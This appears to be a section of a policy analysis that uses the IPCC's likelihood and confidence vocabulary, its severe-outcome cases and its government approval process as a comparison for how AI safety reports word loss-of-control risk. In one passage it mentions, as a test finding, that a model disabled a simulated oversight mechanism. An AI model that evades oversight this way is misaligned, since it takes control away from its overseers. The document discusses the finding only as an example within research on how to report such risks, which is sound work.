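The IPCC often gives no probability for unlikely outcomes with severe effects. It may write that an outcome "cannot be ruled out", or say how confident it is that the outcome will not happen, and it describes the effects separately. The AI reports also give no probability for loss of control. But the IPCC uses a published vocabulary, with rules on when to state a likelihood, so readers can often work out why a number is missing.

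### The likelihood scale

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the current vocabulary in four pages. They separated the probability of an outcome (likelihood) from how well the evidence supports a finding (confidence). For likelihood, each phrase stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
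| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is likely, very likely and extremely likely, and an "unlikely" outcome could have a 30% chance or none. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy" and prefer that authors give actual figures when they have enough information.

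On the IPCC's likelihood scale, "exceptionally unlikely" covers every probability from one in a hundred down to zero. The same term therefore describes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance, even though the first would justify much more spending on prevention.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors who can't estimate a probability to describe the evidence and how much experts agree. These authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because the phrase stands for a probability between a third and two thirds, which they have no grounds to claim.

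### How authors arrive at a confidence level

Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a three-by-three grid, and confidence increases towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high.

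Mastrandrea and colleagues shaded the grid to show the direction but did not assign a fixed confidence level to any square. They did say what authors should report in most of the squares:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
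| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

When authors cannot give a confidence level or a probability, they report their ratings of the evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, high agreement". They also have to explain in the chapter how they reached their judgement, in what is known in the note as a "traceable account". Readers can then check the studies and reasoning behind a rating such as "medium confidence".

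Confidence is not a probability. If an outcome is unlikely, its absence is likely, but low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse does not imply high confidence that it will survive. Poor evidence can leave both claims in doubt.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to present findings of low and very low confidence only for "areas of major concern" and to explain why they included them. If authors follow this advice, a low-confidence finding in a summary is one they considered important enough to report despite the weak evidence.

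### When authors may state a likelihood

The wording authors may use depends on how much researchers know. If researchers understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, authors should report only the evidence and agreement, without a confidence level or likelihood. If researchers know whether a quantity will rise or fall, or roughly how large it is, authors can add a confidence level. If researchers have a range of values, authors can assign a likelihood to that range where possible.

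The rule is stricter for the probability of a single event, such as the collapse of an ocean current. Authors should state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. They can then omit the confidence level, because the likelihood term implies it. When researchers can work out a full probability distribution, authors should present it, including its extremes.

The IPCC has enough evidence to assign a likelihood to some events, such as large volcanic eruptions. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), which condenses the physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, says that at least one large explosive eruption is likely this century. It cites reconstructions of the past 2,500 years, in which such eruptions occurred about twice a century. If eruptions occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in a hundred years is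 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, which is within the range for "likely" and just below the range for "very likely".

Mastrandrea and colleagues accept likelihoods based on formal surveys of expert opinion, as well as those based on historical records or computer models, so a lack of data does not automatically rule out giving a number. They warn, however, that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to those in earlier reports. To counter this, they recommend that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion begins.

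They also ask for findings that are "not so general that they lose substantive meaning". A sentence such as "experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely" is accurate but comes close to failing this test.

### What "low-likelihood, high-impact" means

Allan and colleagues define low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those whose probability is "low or not well known" but whose impact on society and ecosystems could be high. The probability may be poorly known because of deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how probable its outcomes are.

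The IPCC uses "low-likelihood" both for outcomes estimated to be improbable and for outcomes whose probability is unknown. Climate sensitivity, the long-term warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is very likely between 2°C and 5°C. An illustration for the Sixth Assessment Report labels values outside that range as low-likelihood, and "very likely" leaves at most a 10% chance for all of them combined. The rapid disintegration of an Antarctic ice sheet is also called low-likelihood, although nobody has established a comparable number for it.

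Allan and colleagues call a single large volcanic eruption likely, but they give no likelihood for a series of large eruptions within a few decades, which could disturb the climate for much longer. They write that such a series has happened before and "cannot be ruled out", but is too unpredictable to include in their scenarios.

The IPCC reports unlikely outcomes with severe effects separately from the likely range because including them in that range or omitting them would mislead readers. To include the collapse of an ice sheet in the range, the IPCC would have to know how probable the collapse is. If it left the collapse out, a coastal engineer might take the top of the likely range for the worst case.

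The IPCC changed the definition's wording late in the process. Its *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment* (2021) lists edits that bring the full report into line with the summary that governments had approved. One edit replaces "Events" at the start of the definition with "Outcomes/events". The new wording fits slow changes better, since a century of rising seas is more naturally called an outcome than an event.

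Allan and colleagues also state, with high confidence, that the probability of these outcomes increases as the world warms. Like the UN panel's "grows significantly", this gives only the direction of change, but readers can see from the confidence label how firm the evidence is.

### Sea level far above the likely range

Allan and colleagues give ranges for the rise in average sea level under several emissions scenarios, measured from the 1995–2014 average. With very high emissions, the likely rise is 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 and 0.98 to 1.88 metres by 2150. They have medium confidence in these ranges. They add that under the same scenario a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" cannot be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. They have low confidence in this projection.

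The sentence gives no likelihood for a two-metre rise. "Cannot be ruled out" means only that the probability is above zero. Up to about a third of the probability lies outside the likely range. If that third is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of a rise above 1.01 metres is at most about one in six, but readers cannot tell how much of that chance is for rises near two metres.

A dashed curve in the summary's sea-level chart is also easy to misread. It shows the 83rd percentile of projections that include poorly understood ice-sheet processes. The remaining 17% chance of a greater rise applies only within that set of projections, and the IPCC has too little confidence in them to make the curve part of a likely range.

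"Low confidence" in the projection of two and five metres means that the evidence for it is weak, not that such a rise is improbable. The evidence is weak because satellite measurements of ice sheets began only in the 1990s, and because current Earth system models, the most comprehensive climate simulations, do not represent how ice sheets and ocean circulation affect each other. Climate scientists noted both gaps at a workshop in Paris in November 2025, and the proceedings appear in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026).

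The summary also uses "cannot be ruled out" with the opposite label. Allan and colleagues write with *high* confidence that abrupt changes such as strongly increased Antarctic melting cannot be ruled out. The two statements are consistent, because they are sure that nobody can exclude such melting but have little confidence in any particular figure for how far it would raise the sea. An official who reads only the labels could easily conclude that the IPCC contradicts itself.

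The sentence expresses severity in metres. Two metres is about twice the top of the likely range for 2100, and five metres is more than two and a half times the top of the range for 2150. Readers have to look elsewhere to judge how this would affect people. Allan and colleagues expect that by 2100, even without rapid ice loss, extreme sea levels that used to occur once a century will occur at least once a year at more than half of tide gauge locations. They also expect sea levels to remain high for thousands of years.

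The projection also assumes very high emissions, and the IPCC takes no position on the assumptions behind its scenarios. Calculating the overall probability of a two-metre rise would require the chance that emissions follow that path and the chance that the ice sheets then respond badly, and the summary gives neither. The January 2025 AI report has a similar gap in its passage on extremely rapid AI progress.

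### A collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Allan and colleagues say the circulation will very likely weaken this century under every emissions scenario. They have high confidence in the decline but low confidence in its size.

For an abrupt collapse, the IPCC switches from likelihood to confidence. It has "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100" and gives no probability. This means that the evidence and expert agreement moderately support that conclusion, but a reader who takes "medium" as a probability might think a collapse is as likely as not. The statement doesn't cover a gradual collapse or one after 2100.

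An earlier IPCC statement did include a likelihood. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes it as calling a collapse this century "very unlikely", with high confidence. On the IPCC scale, "very unlikely" means a probability between 0 and 10%.

The authors may have changed to "medium confidence" because they considered the evidence less secure, not because they thought a collapse more probable. In that case, they could not have kept "very unlikely" even if they still believed it, because the rule for single events allows a likelihood term only when confidence is high. Allan and colleagues do not give this as their reason, but it fits the wording.

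The IPCC workshop's participants also said that the instruments monitoring the circulation date back only to the 2000s, and that climate models do not capture some of the small-scale ocean processes that affect it.

Allan and colleagues are much more definite about the effects. If the circulation collapsed, it would "very likely" cause abrupt shifts in regional weather. The tropical rain belt would move south, the African and Asian monsoons would weaken, and Europe would become drier. "Very likely" applies only if a collapse happens. A journalist who left out that condition would wrongly report a 90% chance of disrupted monsoons.

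For severe outcomes, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommended judging separately how certain the cause is and how certain its effects would be. Authors can then say a lot about the consequences without claiming to know whether the cause will occur.

| | Sea level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 | Abrupt Atlantic collapse before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | None given; "cannot be ruled out" | None given |
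| Confidence | Low, in the projection | Medium, that it will not happen |
| Severity | About twice the top of the likely range | Abrupt shifts in rainfall and monsoons, "very likely" if it happens |
| Condition | Very high emissions | None stated for emissions |

Readers cannot use the two confidence labels to rank the risks, because one applies to a projection that something could happen and the other to a judgement that something will not.

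### Storylines

A storyline describes step by step how a severe outcome could happen, without giving its probability. The IPCC listed physical climate storylines among the main new topics of the Sixth Assessment Report's physical science volume. The volume's technical summary includes a box on "Low-Likelihood, High-Warming Storylines", which assume that warming is much greater than expected.

A storyline about the Atlantic could begin with rapid melting in Greenland, which adds fresh water to the ocean and helps shut down its circulation. The shutdown weakens the West African monsoon, harvests fail in the Sahel, food prices rise and people leave the worst-affected areas. Even without a probability, a government can use this storyline to work out which of its plans would fail and what it could do beforehand, such as store grain or breed drought-tolerant crops.

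A government needs at least a rough guess at an outcome's probability to decide how much to spend preparing for it. Storylines don't give one, so a finance ministry can't use them to judge whether a grain reserve is a better use of money than a hospital. They are therefore most useful where precautions are cheap or would also help in other situations.

Detail can also mislead, because each added step makes the complete story less probable but may make it easier to believe. If each of four steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Naming a specific cause seems to have had a similar effect in the survey by Grace and colleagues, where it raised the estimates.

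### How consistently authors use the scheme

The vocabulary works only if authors give the words the same meaning. Kause and colleagues tested this in 2018 by asking scientists who were contributing to IPCC reports what range of probabilities combinations such as "likely" with "high confidence" represented. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the official range.

| Combination | Accurate answers |
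|---|---|
| "Likely", high confidence | 50% |
| "Likely", medium confidence | 18% |
| "Very unlikely", high confidence | 42% |
| "Very unlikely", medium confidence | 20% |

The test was somewhat strict. An answer of "60% to 80%" for "likely" would have counted as wrong, although the guidance note calls the boundaries fuzzy. Some respondents may also have answered from memory, whereas an author can look up the scale. Even so, the respondents write IPCC reports, and at best half of their answers matched the official meaning.

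When "medium confidence" replaced "high confidence", the experts moved their probabilities towards 50%, so they judged a "very unlikely" outcome more probable. Under the guidance note, the probability should stay the same and only the strength of support for it should change. Kause and colleagues cite earlier interviews that may help to explain this error. Some IPCC authors regarded confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others understood confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

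Even specialists in this vocabulary can make mistakes. Kause and colleagues give the range for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% in the text of their article, but the correct range is 0–1%.

The experts also departed from the grid when Kause and colleagues showed them a finding with low evidence and low agreement. Under the guidance note, authors should report just those two ratings in that case, but only 12% of the experts declined to assign a confidence level. The survey's format may have encouraged people to pick a level, but the result suggests that many authors think the grid gives a confidence level for every combination of evidence and agreement.

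About 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with roughly half of social scientists, life scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% figure is imprecise, but a difference of this kind is plausible because physical scientists more often work with models that produce probabilities. One participant asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" This is a fair objection, because a likelihood scale is awkward for disputes about which theory to use and for outcomes that depend on what people choose to do.

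These results only partly weaken the case for calibrated language. A reviewer can use the scale to correct an author who misremembers what "very unlikely" means, but has no such scale for checking the AI report's "modest-likelihood".

### What may change in the Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC does not appear to have replaced the 2010 guidance note for its next assessment. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose ways to apply the existing system to research on climate policies. They want authors to base confidence statements on systematic reviews, which gather and compare all the relevant studies by a stated method, and they offer intermediate steps for subjects without such reviews.

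The term "low-likelihood, high-impact" is more likely to change. Participants in the November 2025 workshop, which the IPCC organised with the World Climate Research Programme, agreed that "low-likelihood" is misleading because it suggests the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low, when in many cases the likelihood is uncertain. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" for events "whose probability is not well known" but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale.

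The proposal fixes the main problem with the old term but creates a smaller one, because the new definition covers only unknown probabilities, while the old one also covered low probabilities. If researchers could show that a disaster had a 1% chance, it would no longer fit the definition, however severe. The participants also left open whether the impacts had to be "regional to global" or just "large".

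The workshop participants debated the word "potential" at some length because they wanted a term that did not imply any probability. They also considered "possible" and "plausible". Bengio and colleagues use "plausible" for the view that AI could cause human extinction, and the same concern applies there, since some readers will take the word to mean "fairly likely" and others "not absurd".

The participants also recommended more storylines, including comparisons of the world with and without a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. None of these recommendations is IPCC policy, and the next report does not have to follow them. The proceedings carry a disclaimer that they reflect only the participants' views.

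The physical science volume that the IPCC is preparing has a chapter on unlikely outcomes with severe effects, the first in any IPCC assessment. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of the volume's first-order draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026. In the March 2026 progress report, the chapter's title still contained the words "low-likelihood high impact events".

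## What changes when governments approve the text line by line?

Line-by-line approval usually makes an IPCC summary longer, largely because governments ask for explanations and examples. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared eight Summaries for Policymakers before and after government revisions and found that the text grew by 17% to 53%. But governments may cut a sensitive passage when they cannot agree on it, and in 2014 they removed several figures and most of a section.

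Governments have no power to approve or reject the wording on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's reports. The IPCC's experience is the closest evidence of how they might change that wording if they did.

### Three rounds of review and a plenary

In its rules for preparing reports, the IPCC (2013) provides for three rounds of review:

1. Experts comment on a first draft of the full report, normally for eight weeks and for at least six.
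2. Governments and experts comment on a revised draft for at least eight weeks.
3. Governments comment on the draft Summary for Policymakers, again for at least eight weeks.

The authors then revise the summary and take it to a plenary, where government delegates "approve" it by discussing and agreeing on every line. The delegates only "accept" the much longer chapters behind it, which means they affirm that the material is comprehensive, objective and balanced but do not negotiate its sentences.

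The IPCC's most recent full assessment had 782 authors, who drew on 66,000 articles and received almost 200,000 review comments, according to the study *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) counted 4,954 government comments on a single draft summary, the one on ways to cut emissions. They could count them because the IPCC publishes drafts, comments and the authors' responses after it accepts a report. Readers of the International AI Safety Report have no such record of its drafting.

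A plenary usually lasts about five days and often runs through the night (Hughes, 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). The draft appears on a screen, the passage's authors join the chair on the podium, and delegates propose changes. If the delegates can't agree, the chair sends the governments concerned to a smaller "contact group" or an informal "huddle" to work out new wording with the authors and bring it back to the plenary.

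Some governments take part more than others. On average, 111 governments attended the approval of the report that closes each assessment, but Hughes estimates that only about 30 are very active. In the latest round, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

### What authors can refuse

Authors can reject a change that contradicts the underlying report. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of the concept's history, the authors expected the objections from the review comments and had prepared support for each sentence. The passage stayed in, and Mach and colleagues found that the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

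This protection works poorly against deletions and true qualifications, because they rarely contradict the underlying report. Suppose a plenary had to approve the sentence "Some experts consider loss of control likely." The authors could refuse to change "likely" to "possible", because that would misreport what the experts think. It would be harder for them to refuse the addition of "although most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests" if their chapter said so. If a delegate wanted to delete the whole sentence, the authors would depend on other governments to defend it.

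Delegates also bargain over the words that state how certain a finding is. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed taking "very" out of the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept the word. At another plenary that year, a lead author reportedly walked out after objections from the same two countries had lowered the stated certainty of a finding, although Hughes notes that accounts differ.

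No single government has a formal veto. The rules that Hughes quotes ask delegates to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, they must explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. A government can feel pressure to drop an objection that would be printed. In 1995, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al-Sabban kept opposing wording that a contact group had settled. He told Ben Santer, the lead author, that Santer's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it was going to be the only country named in a footnote.

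In practice, though, persistence often works because time is short. A delegation that keeps objecting on the last night may get a sentence deleted without having to go on record.

Separate rules cover scientific disagreement. The IPCC (2024) requires lead authors to record scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. The 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report impose a similar duty.

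### What each stage adds or removes

Mach and colleagues looked most closely at the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. They found 886 changes between the draft that governments reviewed and the final text. The summary's writers made 598 of these before the plenary, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during it. Mach and colleagues assigned each change up to two purposes. The table gives the main purposes as shares of all those assigned at each stage.

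| Purpose | Authors' changes before the plenary | Changes in the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

Few of the changes at either stage concern "degree of qualification", which presumably covers hedging. This is some evidence that delegates don't spend most of their time softening findings. But a count gives every change equal weight, and removing one "very" from a headline finding could matter more than clarifying fifty captions.

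Mach and colleagues were also judging a process that some of them had helped to run. Christopher Field, one of the four, co-chaired the working group behind that summary. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, he called the approval process "a little jewel". The team's word counts are easy to check, but the purposes they assigned are partly a matter of opinion.

Sensitive passages often grew. Findings on the global economic effects of climate change went from 113 words to 259 after the press covered a leaked draft. Extra words can explain a message, but they can also obscure it. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to obscure the message in 2022, when the summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval.

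Crippa and Bayer examined the written comments on that same summary. Authors acted on 31% of them, and 8% led to a deletion. The 31% includes any change made in response to a comment, however slight, so governments may have got what they asked for less often. Authors were also more receptive to the governments of the countries where they worked. For example, if academics at British institutions made up 12% of the team responsible for a passage, a British comment's chance of success was about nine percentage points higher.

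Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, such as appointments and research funding, but their own experiment does not support that explanation. They invented comments, assigned them to randomly chosen governments and showed them to 167 IPCC authors. The authors did not clearly favour comments from their own government, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Authors may instead find it easier to understand what their own government is asking for.

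### The deletions of 2014

The best-known deletions were from the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, whose draft contained figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a new grouping could have affected what each country had to do. Under the older division into developed and developing countries, developed countries took the lead in cutting emissions. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep that division, while many developed countries wanted categories based on income.

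A contact group met over three days and failed to agree, so the plenary deleted the material. Mach and colleagues counted three deleted figures and ten deleted figure panels. A section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The chapters kept their analysis, but the summary no longer pointed readers to the parts on country groupings.

Authors who were there drew different conclusions. Stavins, who drafted the section on cooperation, wrote that government representatives "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". When some of the press treated this as an attack on the IPCC, Stavins explained in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that he was criticizing only the effect of approval on that section. Other authors published the deleted figures in *Science*. Dubash and two colleagues, whom Mach and colleagues cite, argued that scientists should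 work more closely with governments on future summaries instead of trying to insulate the text from politics.

The dispute depends partly on whether a way of grouping countries is a scientific finding. Each country's emissions are data, but somebody has to choose whether to total them by income, region or treaty status, and each choice makes different countries look responsible. Governments suppressed science if the grouping was a finding, but if it was a choice of presentation, they had a reasonable claim to a say in it. Even then, deleting every version left readers with less information than printing two would have.

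Passages on loss of control contain both findings and choices of presentation. The statement that a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in a test is a finding. The number of groups into which experts are sorted is a choice of presentation: the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report used three, and the 2026 edition uses two. Governments would have a better case for debating how experts are grouped than for debating test results, but line-by-line approval lets them bargain over both in the same way.

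Governments did not always delete text on sensitive subjects. In 2014, after long discussion, one plenary approved a box of findings relevant to the UN climate convention's central objective, and the box grew by a third. Later that year, another plenary deleted a box on the same subject from a different summary. Mach and colleagues think the skill of the chairs and the mood of the meeting explain much of the difference.

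### Which governments end up on the same side

Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, matched 574 statements from six summaries to records of which governments had supported or opposed changes to them. The main division was between two groups of large emitters, older industrial powers such as the United States and emerging economies such as India. Large emitters clashed less often with the countries most vulnerable to climate change.

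The large emitters disagreed with each other less when the science was uncertain. Hai attributes this to a shared interest, since vague findings weaken the case for costly action by any of them. Hai calls the result suggestive, and the records do not name the countries that speak in contact groups, where much of the hard bargaining happens.

If the pattern carried over to AI, approval would be riskiest for statements like those on loss of control, because the evidence is uncertain and the few countries with leading AI developers might all prefer mild wording, even if they compete in other ways. A second study of the IPCC, *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025), found that governments comment most on passages that touch their own industries and interests. It lists AI among the fields where governments may try to exert similar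 influence. But with AI, unlike climate change, a government cannot easily shift the consequences of losing control of its own country's systems onto other countries.

### What the world gets in return

Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science later. According to the book chapter *Governmental Approval*, delegates generally expect that nobody will question approved statements in other international forums, especially the UN climate negotiations. If a minister's delegation had approved the words "early signs of relevant capabilities", the minister would find it hard to dismiss them as alarmism.

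Governments' commitment to a text they have approved has limits. At the 2018 climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

Governments can also use what a summary leaves out. Hai recounts how fossil fuel producers got references to phasing out fossil fuels removed during the Sixth Assessment. In December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. A spokesperson said this was just quoting the science. An approved text on AI that left out human extinction could be used the same way, even if the underlying chapter discussed extinction at length.

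The procedure is also slow. The three rounds of review take at least 22 weeks unless governments agree to shorten them, not counting the time authors need for revisions. Under its normal rules, the IPCC could not have produced anything as quickly as the UN panel produced its September brief.

Governments also control the timetable, and they have argued about it throughout the current assessment. Many want all three main volumes in time for the 2028 Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others want more time to review the drafts before approval (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four schedules, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). In all four, the first volume appears in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029.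 The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so two of the three volumes would miss it under any of them.

Governments chose none of the proposed timetables for the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7). It was the sixth meeting in a row to end without agreement on one. At an online session in early December, they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

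The IPCC selected authors for these volumes in August 2025, at least 32 months before the first will appear. At the pace METR most recently estimated, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double almost nine times in 32 months. But writing and review take up most of that time, so dropping the plenary alone would not make an IPCC-style report fast enough to keep up with AI.

### Middle ways for AI

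While governments were still negotiating the form of the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (AIGI is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). Independent experts would write a yearly report, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the text, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus. Morse and colleagues departed from the IPCC's reliance on consensus mainly because a yearly report on a fast-moving subject cannot wait for every government to agree.

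| | Who decides the final wording | What an objecting government can do | Public review comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Governments by consensus, while authors check it against the chapters | Hold up consensus or have its view recorded | Yes, after acceptance |
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair | Object through its nominee, who could request a note of dissent under the 2024 rules | No |
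| UN panel | The panel's 40 experts | Nothing formal | None published |
| Morse and colleagues' proposal | The experts, unless two thirds of the council overrule them | Add a footnote | Not specified |

If all 40 states voted, changing a sentence would require 27 votes. A government that disliked a statement on loss of control could not remove it alone and would have to object publicly, under its own name. This would address the quiet deletions that the IPCC's procedure allows.

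But the same rule would let 27 governments rewrite the sentence against the experts' wishes. IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, but the proposal does not give the experts that right. Fourteen states could also block approval of the whole report, and might threaten to do so to get changes they lacked the votes for. Footnotes could also become a weaker deterrent. Saudi Arabia stood alone in 1995 and was embarrassed by the prospect of a footnote, but a dozen governments that signed the same one would have little to fear. The General Assembly created the panel without a council of states.

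Pouget and colleagues would instead keep a fast, independent report separate from the slower UN process. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, adds that the fast report could feed into the UN's work. Keeping the two separate would protect urgent warnings from negotiation. But governments could commit themselves only to the slower text, which might describe obsolete AI systems. They could also cite whichever report suited them when the two differed. The plan is only partly in place, because both existing assessments are independent and neither binds governments to its findings.

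Governments could also borrow the IPCC's category of acceptance and endorse an AI report as balanced without negotiating its sentences. Acceptance would take days at most. But a government that objected to one paragraph on loss of control could then withhold support from the whole report, and outsiders might never learn which paragraph it was. Something like this may have happened when the United States declined to sign the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

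The AI reports could also publish their drafts, reviewers' comments and the writers' responses, as the IPCC does, without adopting its plenary. Readers could then see whether a government or company had asked for softer wording on loss of control, and whether the writers had agreed. But some reviewers would probably comment less frankly, or phone the writers instead.

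## Does drafting by consensus understate severe risks or overstate them?

Climate science offers more evidence that consensus drafting understates severe risks than that it overstates them. Some IPCC projections have turned out too low, others about right and a few too high. There is no comparable record for loss of control, so critics who find the International AI Safety Report too alarming or too mild have to argue from who wrote it, what the writers included and how accurate their smaller forecasts have been.

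### How agreement can distort an estimate

Suppose three roofers have to give a homeowner a single quote. They agree that new tiles will cost between £5,000 and £7,000, but disagree about whether the beams underneath are rotten. One expects another £8,000 of work, one expects none, and the third won't guess until the old tiles are off. The tile price is the only figure all three accept, so they write "£5,000 to £7,000, excluding timber". The quote is accurate, but the owner may well budget for £7,000.

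Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues made a similar complaint about the IPCC in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that its emphasis on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then became anchored to the published numbers. They thought that, with the basic science established, governments most needed to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus might exclude or play down.

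An omission can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on what is left out. In a passage reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, Oppenheimer and colleagues write that most models of the cost of cutting emissions left out technical progress that responds to economic conditions and policy, which presumably made the cuts look too expensive.

### The ice missing from the 2007 range

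In 2007, the IPCC's summary projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection included the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers and a gradual response from the ice sheets, but excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. A note in the table described the figures as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

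The 2001 assessment had given 9 to 88 centimetres, so the top of the range fell by 29 centimetres. Yet new observations showed that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated. That ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres.

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues describe four options open to the IPCC authors, who could use the existing ice-sheet models and add warnings, present several rough estimates side by side, label their range a probable lower bound, or make no forecast of how much ice flow would accelerate. They chose the last, and added only a small allowance for ice continuing to flow at its recent rate.

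*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O’Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) used interviews with scientists and IPCC documents to examine why the IPCC's sea-level authors left the ice out. It concluded that new data were the main reason, but that the way the IPCC chose its writing teams and divided work between chapters made agreement harder. Judith Curry, a climate scientist and critic of the IPCC, posted long extracts from the study in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). According to those extracts, the interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Other IPCC authors who disagreed about how much the climate warms in response to carbon dioxide had published the full spread of estimates. The IPCC's commitment to consensus therefore did not force the sea-level authors to leave the ice out.

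Susan Solomon and other IPCC authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the 2007 critique contained several misleading statements. They pointed out that the summary did warn, in words, that the ice sheets could contribute more. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that a warning in the text does not make up for a number in a prominent table: "Numbers are powerful, grabbing the readers' attention, whereas qualifications are often ignored." People were citing the 59 centimetres as a maximum without the qualification.

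Several of the sea-level authors also told Brysse and colleagues' interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available. They had little to work with, because nobody had published a new projection of the global total between the 2001 and 2007 assessments. Their refusal to invent a number is easier to defend than the way they presented the range. They could have called 59 centimetres a lower bound for the worst case without claiming to know more, and that would probably have misled fewer readers.

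The scientists themselves decided to omit the acceleration, so keeping governments away from the text, as both AI assessments do, does not prevent this kind of understatement.

### "Least drama"

Brysse and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They also have more to fear from colleagues and the press for raising a false alarm than for missing a real danger. The climate modeller James Hansen (2007) had called a similar tendency "scientific reticence" and warned that too much caution about ice sheets could "lock in future disasters".

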